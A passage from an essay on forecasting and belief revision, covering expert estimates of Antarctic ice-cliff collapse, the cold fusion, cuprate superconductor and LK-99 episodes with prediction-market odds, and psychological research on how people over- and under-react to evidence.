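| 95th percentile | 84 cm | 73 cm | 170 cm |

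The rise from 84 to 170 cm overstates the specialists' revision, because the second figure assumes an extra 1.5 °C of warming. The 2012 figure assumes warming halfway between the two temperatures used in 2018. Averaging the 2018 estimates for those temperatures gives a median of about 31 cm and a 95th percentile of about 122 cm. This comparison is rough, because it assumes that ice loss rises linearly with temperature and ignores differences in the questions and starting years. Still, it suggests that the specialists changed their median very little and raised their 95th percentile by nearly 40 cm. In the broad surveys, which cover every source of sea-level rise, the 95th percentile for 2100 rose by only 8 cm.

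Part of the increase in the specialists' estimates came from a change in method. Bamber and Aspinall had relied on simple assumptions in 2012 about whether extreme losses tend to happen together. In 2018 the organisers asked the specialists about this, for example whether very fast ice flow in West Antarctica in 2100 would be accompanied by very fast flow in East Antarctica. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15 per cent. Dividing the rough figure of 122 cm by 1.15 to remove this effect still leaves about 106 cm.

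The specialists also worked closer to the new research. Bamber and colleagues think ice cliffs, studies of past warm periods and faster melting in Greenland all probably influenced them. In the specialists' estimates for 5 °C of warming, Antarctica supplies about 70 per cent of the loss in the tenth of outcomes with the greatest total ice loss, compared with about half on average.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, report that the same panel ranked the loss of support from ice shelves, rather than cliff collapse, first among the causes of uncertainty for West Antarctica. The specialists thought cliff collapse would become more important between 2100 and 2300, as more shelves disappear. They were almost as uncertain about meltwater running off Greenland as about ice flow in West Antarctica. At the 95th percentile,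 these could add 74 cm and 91 cm respectively. Greenland's runoff doesn't involve falling cliffs, so even the specialists' wider tail can't all be a response to the 2016 model.

How the organisers combined the answers also matters. The specialist panels averaged whole probability distributions. If one of eight equally weighted experts gives a disaster a 20 per cent chance and the others give it none, the average is still 2.5 per cent. Horton and colleagues used a statistical model that reduces the influence of unusual answers. One of their respondents gave a 17 per cent chance of a rise of 4.8 metres or more by 2100, but in their pooled distribution the chance is practically zero.

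In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal made a related criticism of the 2012 panel, arguing that its single pooled distribution hid strong disagreement among its members. Bamber and colleagues describe a later exercise that supports this concern, in which nine experts answered questions about 3 °C of warming. When the organisers weighted every expert equally, the median was 58 cm and the 95th percentile 112 cm. When they used the weights that performed best on the test questions, only two experts counted, and the figures fell to 31 and 72 cm. The choice of weights changed the median far more than six years of research seem to have done. Readers of a pooled forecast therefore need to see the individual answers before concluding that experts have changed their minds or that they agree.

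### The evidence against rapid collapse

Nearly everyone accepts that a tall enough ice cliff will fall. Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* quotes the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem: "The question is how fast that will happen". In the terms of the battery example, researchers have mostly doubted the mechanism's strength and asked what might counteract it.

In 2019, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues re-examined the evidence from ancient sea levels and found that a model could match it without collapsing cliffs. Horton and colleagues add that more ocean warming, or the effects of meltwater on the ocean, might produce an even better match. If models with and without the mechanism fit the ancient evidence about equally well, that evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change a forecast. Edwards's paper appeared so soon before the second survey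 that it may have had little time to influence the answers.

The 2018 specialists seem to have been cautious about the mechanism even before that. Their median estimates for Antarctica fall between Edwards's projections with and without cliff collapse, but closer to those without.

Jeremy Bassis helped calculate the limit on cliff height that DeConto and Pollard used. In 2021 he and his colleagues modelled ice flowing and breaking at the same time. The University of Michigan's *‘Doomsday Glacier’ may be more stable than initially feared* reports that ice can spread and thin faster than it breaks, which lowers the cliff and can stop the collapse. Icebergs that run aground in front of the glacier can also push back against it. Bassis did not rule out serious losses, since a tall cliff could still retreat by a few kilometres a year.

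The next test was on Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, which is about 120 km wide and especially vulnerable. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century* (2024), Morlighem, Bassis, Benn and colleagues put a more physically realistic rule for cliff failure into three models and removed the floating ice shelf all at once. The glacier did not retreat further this century in any of the models. Without the shelf, it sped up towards the sea, which thinned its front and lowered the cliff before a runaway collapse could begin.

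Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, re-examined the rule that DeConto and Pollard had used. They found that reliable results required a grid finer than 2 km, at least five times as fine as the 2016 grid. In their simulations, cliffs at tall glacier fronts began to retreat, but the ice soon thinned and the retreat reversed. Where the ice moves slowly and its cliffs already stand more than 80 metres high, the rule produced a retreat that nobody observes. This last result is more damaging to the 2016 projections than the reversal, because it compares the rule with real cliffs instead of with another model.

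The newer work also has limits. Apart from that comparison, it consists of simulations, as the original demonstration did. Morlighem's three models used the same rule for cliff failure, so they are not three fully independent tests, and some researchers worked on several of these studies. The results apply mainly to one region and to this century or present conditions. They are good evidence against a rapid collapse of Thwaites by 2100, but much weaker evidence against one by 2300, when Antarctica could be far warmer.

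### Whether experts have moved back

DeConto and Pollard's own projections have come down. In 2016, their average projection for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 105 cm, assuming high emissions and the higher estimates of ancient sea levels. In 2021, after DeConto and his colleagues had updated the climate and calibration data, their 95th percentile was 60 cm, according to Bamber and colleagues. The reduction is larger than the 45 cm difference between these figures, because the first is an average and the second is near the top of the projected range.

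The IPCC never made rapid cliff collapse part of its main forecast. In 2019 it added marine ice sheet instability to that forecast but not cliff collapse, and the top of its likely range rose from 0.98 to 1.10 m. Its next full assessment gave cliff collapse a separate scenario, with twice as much sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 as in other models, and called it low likelihood. This let the IPCC warn planners without letting one disputed model dominate the main range. But "low likelihood" could mean 1 per cent or 10, and a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know which. Later readers also have no number to compare with the IPCC's next judgment.

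The four elicitations can't show whether experts as a whole have moved back toward their earlier forecasts, because the specialists met in early 2018 and the second broad survey closed in June 2019, before most of the evidence against rapid collapse existed. Experts who widened their range for 2100 because of the 2016 model now have good reason to narrow it, but the case for lowering the forecasts for 2300 is weaker.

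Some recent research supports high forecasts for the distant future. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that today's warming may already have committed about 40 per cent of West Antarctica's ice to long-term loss. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025), a complete collapse of the part of the ice sheet that rests far below sea level would raise the sea by more than 3 metres. Marine ice sheet instability could cause either outcome without collapsing cliffs, though more slowly.

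Forecasts for Thwaites have also risen for other reasons. In October, UC Irvine (2026) announced a model in which warm, pressurised seawater reaches a larger area beneath the ice. The model projects up to 30 mm of sea-level rise from Thwaites by 2100, twice the earlier estimates, even without further warming. This is a large revision for one glacier, but 30 mm is only about 4 per cent of the 77 cm that DeConto and Pollard's main run gave for the whole of Antarctica.

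Thwaites may soon provide full-scale evidence. Live Science's *'Poised to disintegrate'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Robert Larter of the British Antarctic Survey expected the glacier's eastern ice shelf to break up within the year. If the break-up exposes a tall cliff that thins and stays put, it will support Morlighem's models. A cliff that keeps collapsing for several kilometres inland would be strong evidence against them. If the exposed front is too low to fail under its own weight, the break-up will provide little evidence about ice cliffs.

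## Claimed demonstrations: cold fusion, new superconductors and LK-99

DeConto and Pollard's computer model did produce collapsing cliffs, and the dispute was over whether real ice would do the same. Sometimes the reported result is wrong, so a forecaster has to decide how much to revise a probability in the days or months before another laboratory has repeated the experiment. There are dated records of how people made that decision after three announcements, one of which reported a real result.

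### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones, and it normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei repel each other.

Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with one extra neutron. Their electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They proposed that the deuterium nuclei packed inside the metal were fusing. Their main evidence was that the cell gave off more heat than the current and ordinary chemistry could explain.

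This conflicted with some very well-tested physics. Deuterium nuclei sit further apart in palladium than in a molecule of deuterium gas, which doesn't fuse. The heat also came without the radiation that should accompany it. About half of all fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron, and the average fusion yields about 3.65 million electron volts. One watt of heat would therefore require:

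- about 1.7 trillion fusions a second
- about 0.85 trillion neutrons a second

If ordinary fusion had produced the heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported, the radiation would have been deadly to anyone working beside the cell. They reported millions of times fewer neutrons than that much fusion would release, and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. Their claim therefore required nuclei to fuse at room temperature and to do so without the usual products.

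Even so, confirmations came quickly. On 10 April a team at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and later that day a team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its result three days later, after finding that its detector gave false readings when it got warm. Stanford researchers also reported excess heat, but by the end of April other laboratories were finding nothing.

On 1 May physicists at a meeting in Baltimore heard that a careful attempt to reproduce cold fusion at Caltech had failed. Eight of the nine leading speakers declared the original claim dead, and the ninth abstained. This was the closest thing to a survey of physicists that spring, though nine speakers at a session full of negative results aren't a representative sample of the profession. Around 1990 the software company Project Xanadu let its employees bet on cold fusion in a small internal market,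 but by then most physicists had made up their minds.

In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy found the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive. It opposed special funding but was open to modest support for well-designed experiments. Utah's legislature had already set aside $5 million within weeks of the cold fusion announcement, and the National Cold Fusion Institute opened in August 1989 and closed in June 1991.

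In 2004 the department asked 18 reviewers to look again at the evidence for cold fusion. They split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. On whether nuclear reactions were taking place, twelve were unconvinced, five found the evidence somewhat convincing and one was convinced. Some reviewers evidently accepted that the heat was real but were not convinced that nuclear reactions produced it. A forecaster should also judge the two claims separately, because unexplained heat could have many causes other than fusion.

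### The copper-oxide superconductors, 1986 and 1987

A superconductor has no electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior, which physicists call the Meissner effect. The accepted theory, from 1957, explained how vibrations in a metal help electrons pair up and move without resistance. Many physicists thought this kind of pairing would stop working above about 30 K, and the record temperature for superconductivity had stood at 23 K since 1973.

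In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at up to 35 K in a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. Ceramics are usually poor conductors, and the two men cautiously put the word "possible" in their title. The paper appeared in September, and by December groups in Tokyo and Houston had confirmed the effect. The Tokyo group had also seen the ceramic expel a magnetic field. Early in 1987 a related material reached 93 K, the 140-year jump described earlier. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn.

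Physicists accepted the result within months although nobody could explain it, and they still have no agreed theory of these materials. A missing explanation is much weaker evidence against a claim than a conflict with direct measurements. The old limit of 30 K was a rough estimate for one kind of electron pairing, so a new kind of material could exceed it without contradicting any measurement. Cold fusion, by contrast, required a familiar reaction to stop producing particles that physicists had measured many times.

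Many people in 1987 hoped that room-temperature superconductors would come next. Laboratories reported hints of superconductivity at far higher temperatures, but so few of these results could be reproduced that physicists began to call them "unidentified superconducting objects". Most of the recorded hopes gave no dates or probabilities, so they are hard to score.

The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure rose from 93 K in 1987 to 133 K in 1993, when it was set by a mercury compound. That was about 6.7 K a year, a rate that would have brought the record to room temperature, about 293 K, by around 2017. In 2026 the record is 151 K, in the same mercury compound. The gain since 1993 has averaged about 0.5 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. Lanthanum decahydride superconducts at about 250 K, but only under some 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure.

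The mechanism was real and the jump happened, but the further jump that people inferred from it did not. Confirming that one material superconducts at 93 K is weak evidence of whether another will at 293 K, so the two forecasts need separate conditions.

### LK-99, July and August 2023

On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted a paper claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) lists the main evidence, including a sharp drop in resistance and a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet. One corner stayed on the magnet, and even full levitation would not have proved superconductivity, because graphite can levitate without being a superconductor.

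The recipe for LK-99 was simple. The chemist Derek Lowe wrote on 26 July, in a column reproduced in the forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, that the claim would either collapse or be confirmed very quickly, as the 1987 discoveries had been. He also noted that every earlier claim of this sort had failed. That day the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023). The last community forecast was 10 per cent.

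Bettors on two prediction markets were more hopeful. Manifold uses play money, and Polymarket uses a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The rules of the main Manifold question, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), required zero resistance, a phase change and the Meissner effect. *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024) puts Manifold's starting price at around 20 per cent.

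By 31 July, physicists in Shenyang had published calculations that offered some theoretical support for LK-99, but groups in New Delhi and Beijing had made samples and found no superconductivity. In *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Manifold and Polymarket prices were within one percentage point of each other. He thought Metaculus's forecast was much lower because its question covered only the first replication attempt, while the markets would pay out on any successful replication.

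The odds moved most on 1 August, after Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a simulation in which LK-99 had "flat bands", a pattern of electron energies common in high-temperature superconductors. investingLive's *Superconductor optimism grows as scientists find more signs that it's real* (2023) reported that the odds on Polymarket had jumped to better than even within hours of the paper. The same day, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology posted a video of their own sample partly levitating.

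The price was already falling by that evening, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *my current lk99 questions*. A reader with a doctorate in simulating such materials replied that flat bands also appear in many materials that superconduct only near 20 K, and in some where another effect prevents superconductivity. He said the simulation was evidence in favour, "but very weak". Griffin herself had warned in her paper that the promising flat bands appeared only if the copper atoms took one position in the crystal, and that they would more readily take another.

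Over the next week the price fell as weaknesses in the original evidence came out. Saleem's *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor* gives a Polymarket price of 26 per cent in early August, by which time a Korean scientific society had called the evidence insufficient. The price had fallen to about 14 per cent before a Beijing group convincingly explained the drop in resistance. LK-99 samples contained an impurity, copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes at about 385 K, sharply lowering its resistance. After that paper the price was about 8 per cent.

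Later in August, researchers in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators. Scientific American reported that ferromagnetism, the ordinary magnetism of iron, could account for the partial levitation. Manifold's question resolved to No in January 2025. After LK-99, forecasters do not seem to have expected a quick success elsewhere. In 2025, the median forecast listed beside Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023) was that superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure would arrive in September 2052.

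### Whether the LK-99 bettors overreacted

The reported peak market probability differs between sources. *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* shows Manifold at around 60 per cent, while Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), gives highs in the 40s on Manifold and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi. The figures may come from different times or different questions. Alexander wrote that by 28 August the markets had fallen to between 5 and 10 per cent.

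Alexander thinks the bettors were foolish to put the probability so high. He argues that prices followed media excitement, while the best physicists he knew were very sceptical throughout. The largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from superforecasters and people with strong betting records, and he found nobody comparable among the largest bettors in favour. He had bet against it himself, making $30 on Kalshi, so he is not a neutral source. A 45 per cent forecast also isn't foolish merely because the event didn't happen.

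The reaction to the simulation is better evidence of a mistake. The price jumped although nobody had learned anything new about a real sample, and just after two laboratories had tried and failed to make the material. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, described earlier, a path from 20 per cent to 60 and then to nearly zero has a total movement of 0.52, compared with an expected 0.16. With a peak of 45 per cent, the total is still about 0.27. Movement this large is what we would expect if bettors overreacted, but one series can't prove that they did.

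*Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* reports a calmer series of estimates, which its contributors revised step by step as papers on LK-99 accumulated. The probability started at 20 per cent, never passed 30 per cent, and fell below 1 per cent by mid-September. The contributors built the method after the answer was known and adjusted the starting figure, so the estimates show what a patient reader of the papers might have believed, but not that anyone would have reached them at the time.

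Specialists also had trouble interpreting the evidence. One physicist who replied to Yudkowsky first thought the magnetic data could be explained without superconductivity. On a second reading, he thought one graph was nearly impossible without it, then added that a calibration error could have produced the graph. His reasoning was sensible each time, but even an expert outside the laboratory often can't tell a remarkable material from a badly calibrated instrument.

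### What the other laboratories repeated

| | Cold fusion | Copper oxides | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 1989 | September 1986 | July 2023 |
| Fit with established theory | Contradicted well-measured nuclear reactions | Exceeded a rough limit; nobody could explain it | Broke no known law; the explanation was speculative |
| What others repeated | Excess heat, and neutrons for three days | Superconductivity, including the Meissner effect | Partial levitation and the drop in resistance |
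| Time until most experts agreed | About six weeks | About three months | About three weeks |
| Change of opinion | From excitement to rejection | From doubt to acceptance | On Polymarket, from over 50% to 10% or less in under four weeks |

All three claims attracted apparent confirmations, so counting confirmations would not have distinguished the true claim from the two false ones. For the false claims, other laboratories had mostly reproduced an ambiguous sign that a faulty instrument or an impurity could also produce. For the true claim, the Tokyo group repeated a measurement that is very hard to explain without superconductivity.

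Laboratories that followed the LK-99 recipe got the same copper sulphide impurity, and so the same misleading drop in resistance. Their results didn't depend on the Korean team's honesty or skill, but they were subject to the same error. The Beijing group learned more by testing copper sulphide on its own.

### A rule for revising before replication

These cases suggest a four-step rule. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9.

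1. Start from the share of similar announcements that have held up. This already takes the announcement into account, so its publication is no reason to revise again.
2. Write down the decisive measurement, meaning a result that errors and impurities would rarely produce.
3. Until an independent laboratory reports that measurement, let all the other favourable evidence together no more than double the odds.
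4. Multiply the odds by ten when one laboratory reports it, and by ten again when a second does so with its own samples and instruments.

Careful attempts that fail should lower the odds, though the first failure may lower them only slightly if the material is hard to make. The factors of two and ten are judgments. A factor of ten would be right if the decisive measurement gave a positive result for 90 per cent of true claims and, through error, for 9 per cent of false ones.

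For the first step, suppose a forecaster knows of eight similar claims and all eight failed. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next claim a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. The test below uses 10 per cent for all three claims, so that no starting figure is chosen to suit a known outcome.

| | Cold fusion | Copper oxides | LK-99 |
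|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After ambiguous support | 18% (heat at Texas A&M) | No change | 18% (simulation and levitation video) |
| After one decisive report | 69% (neutrons at Georgia Tech), then back to 18% | 53% (Tokyo) | None came |
| After a second | None came | 92% (Houston) | None came |

The rule does well on LK-99 because its ceiling of 18 per cent is far below the market peak, even before adjusting for the two early failures. On the copper oxides, it would have left a forecaster too doubtful from September to December 1986, but that is a minor drawback when the alternative is to believe every similar announcement.

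The method nearly fails on cold fusion. A forecaster who treated any neutrons as decisive would have put the probability at 69 per cent for three days in April. The second step prevents this if the forecaster applies it strictly, because the decisive measurement was enough neutrons to match the heat, and Georgia Tech had not reported that. Established theory should also have lowered the starting probability. Starting from 1 per cent, even a forecaster who accepted any neutrons would have gone no higher than 17 per cent.

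These three cases also inspired the rule, so they can't validate it, but they do show which inputs matter most. Yudkowsky suggests a way to estimate those inputs in his post. For each piece of evidence, he asks what would best explain it if the claim were false, and how probable that explanation would have seemed beforehand. He had planned to calculate a probability for LK-99 but gave up when he realised how unsure he was of these answers. A forecaster who is that unsure has little reason to move far from the starting probability.

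Other people's forecasts can improve that starting figure if the forecasters know the field. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets where researchers bet on whether 104 social and behavioural science findings would replicate, and market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73 per cent of them. The researchers were judging routine findings in their own or neighbouring fields. The LK-99 markets attracted many newcomers who had heard about the material on social media, so their price deserved less weight.

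Waiting for replication is easy when any competent laboratory can repeat the work in a week, but harder when few can. In 2020 a group at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 15 °C in a tiny sample under extreme pressure. *Nature* published the paper and didn't retract it until September 2022. A forecaster following the rule would have stayed at 18 per cent or less for those two years, and would have had to use that figure for any decision that couldn't wait.

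## Errors people make when they revise, and how to catch them

The LK-99 bettors raised their odds most sharply after a computer simulation, which was weak evidence about a real material. In experiments where the right answer is known, psychologists have found that people overreact to weak evidence in this way, and that they barely revise their estimates when the evidence is strong. People also tend to find an outcome more probable after being asked to explain it. A demonstrated mechanism could have the same effect, because it provides a ready-made explanation of a jump.

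### Explaining an event makes it seem more probable

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and three colleagues gave participants case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made it seem more likely to them.

Imagining an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and those who imagined Gerald Ford winning leaned towards Ford. The two groups can't both have learned something about the election, so the imagining itself must have shifted their predictions.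 In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argues that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem and what information they look for, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. The effect seems solid, since Tešić and Hahn wrote much later that research has consistently found it. But the experiments described here used elections and everyday events, so we can't infer from them how many points an engineer adds to a forecast after explaining how a new battery would transform cycling.

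Koehler thinks that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. If so, a forecaster who makes a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a jump if a mechanism works, may become more confident that the mechanism works simply by supposing that it does. She can offset this by spending as much time supposing that it fails.

### Detailed stories and lists of routes

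In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and completely suspend relations with the United States that year. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

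An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rules out the possibility that the first group took its question to mean a suspension *without* an invasion, since each group saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with.

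The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed how much such results reveal about human reasoning. He argued, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that many of these biases disappear when the experimenter asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported that frequencies greatly reduce the conjunction fallacy. A forecaster can use this remedy without settling the dispute. She can ask how many of 100 new electrode materials will reach the shops within five years, and then how many of the 100 will do so *after* a big manufacturer buys the patent. She will find it hard to give a larger number for the second question, because it counts only some of the materials counted in the first.

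We can't tell from the Istanbul estimates which group was further from the truth. The analysts who saw the short statement may not have thought of Poland, in which case their figure was too low. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler proposed support theory to explain this effect. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and naming the ways something could happen usually raises its judged probability.

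In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. On average they gave natural causes 58 per cent. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates averaged 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73. The true share was over 90 per cent, so here the list made people more accurate.

Listing the ways an event could happen can raise or lower its estimated probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual causes of death, such as pneumonia, diabetes or cirrhosis, could lower people's estimate for disease as a whole. Listing the routes to a jump is a sensible way for a forecaster to find ones she has missed, but it becomes a source of error when she spells out five routes and leaves "no jump" as a single vague possibility.

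Working through detailed scenarios can lead experts to overestimate how likely each one is. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had some political experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada and of Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The experts who were normally more open-minded and more accurate inflated their figures the most, apparently because they easily saw merit in each story.

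### Moving too little on strong evidence

The classic evidence of under-reaction comes from experiments with bags of poker chips. In an example from Ward Edwards's 1968 review, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70 and 80 per cent.

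In one problem, a bag is equally likely to hold 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, or the reverse. Chips are drawn one at a time and replaced, and the sample contains four more reds than blues. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then 97 per cent. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red, so the likelihood ratio is (7/3)^4, or about 30. An answer of 75 per cent implies a ratio of only 3, little more than a single red chip justifies. Edwards called this tendency to revise too little conservatism, and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

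Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey, which Augenblick and colleagues cite, covers 500 variants of this kind of experiment in 21 papers. Benjamin calls under-reaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". But the evidence in all those variants was fairly strong, because even the less lopsided of the bags held at least 60 per cent of one colour.

The experts Tetlock studied had published views to defend. For some questions, he asked them in advance how probable each outcome was if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, so that he could calculate how much each expert should revise their confidence in their view once the outcome was known. Experts whose expected outcome happened revised by roughly as much as their own figures required, but those whose expected outcome didn't happen revised much less than they should have. They often said that the event had almost happened, that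 an unforeseeable shock had prevented it, or that they were right about everything except the timing. Any of these can be true, but the experts seldom gave comparable reasons for discounting their successes.

### Why people overreact and under-react

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler proposed an explanation for why people overreact to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. People usually know which way a piece of news should move them but are unsure how far, so they assume its strength is moderate.

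Experimenters recruited 500 people online and told them about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it. The participants then estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The experimenters varied the mix of suits to produce 16 strengths of evidence, some much weaker than earlier researchers had used. On average, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Their estimates were about right when 64 per cent of a deck was of one suit.

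The average participant acted as if the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, S, were 0.88 × S^0.76. The next table applies that formula to a forecaster who starts at 10 per cent.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct revised forecast | Their revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 17% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 3.3 | 33% | 27% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69% | 46% |

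The error in the top row can add up because weak evidence arrives often. Twenty independent news items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should together take the forecaster from 10 to 23 per cent. If she overrates each one, she ends at 40 per cent. A year of minor announcements may therefore move her nearly as far as a decisive test would. This calculation extrapolates somewhat beyond the results, because the lowest starting probability in the experiments was 25 per cent.

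The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at various points in an invented game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence. Prices of options on the American stock market swung too much when the outcome was months away, but moved by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. When experts forecast whether a jump will happen within ten years, most daily news will be weak evidence because the outcome is so far away.

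An independent experiment by Ba, Bohren and Imas confirmed much of the pattern, but the pattern isn't universal. The theory applies when people know which way the news points. If they are unsure of the direction, as a reader might be about an ambiguous magnetic measurement, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to revise their beliefs too little. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* also presents a model in which the pattern can break down when people ignore several features of the evidence at once.

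People tend to underrate how strongly several pieces of evidence support a conclusion in combination. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* shows that they miss how strongly two weak signs can together support a rare event. Suppose a jump has a 1 per cent chance, and two independent tests each give a result ten times as probable if it is coming. Either result alone raises the forecast to 9 per cent. Both together raise it to 50 per cent, but someone who averages the two forecasts would stay at 9.

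A forecaster can both underestimate and overestimate the same mechanism. She may be slow to accept a clean test showing that a battery material works, because people tend to underreact to strong evidence. Once she accepts it, she may picture the bicycles that would use the material so vividly that she forgets nobody has funded a factory to make it. These errors partly cancel, so her overall forecast can look reasonable even though both of its parts are wrong. If the next piece of news changes only one part, the errors may no longer cancel, and her forecast may be far off.

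### Do accurate forecasters move in small steps?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters who answered 481 questions in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. They measured how often and by how much each person revised on half of the questions, then used this to predict accuracy on the other half. Their accuracy score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5.

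| Habit of revising | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five and changed it by 11 points. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged were slightly less accurate than others.

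Forecasters would not generally do better by shrinking their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone had moved 30 per cent less, the final forecasts got worse. About 65 per cent of forecasters would have done better with larger moves, though the average gain was tiny. The people who took small steps had mostly started with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. The frequent revisers had no such head start but improved over time.

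The organisers gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour's lesson on base rates, combining sources and revising. The lesson didn't tell them to make small revisions, but their revisions were 12 per cent smaller than the other forecasters' and their accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent better. The researchers estimated that the smaller revisions accounted for about 29 per cent of the improvement in accuracy. Starting from a base rate probably helped by limiting how far a striking piece of news could move the forecast.

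A rare, decisive demonstration differs from most of what these forecasters faced. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to fields such as drug trials, where the public sees a few highly informative results. In their tournament, 73 per cent of the questions depended on timing, such as whether an event would happen by a deadline, and ended with nothing having changed. A forecaster does well on such questions just by lowering her probability of a change a little every week.

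For the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was only about a third as strong, and too weak to distinguish from chance. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of these questions to be included. Atanasov and colleagues believe their main result would hold if more questions had ended in change, but this comparison gives little support for that. Revising often was still associated with better accuracy on these questions, so it is the safer habit to copy.

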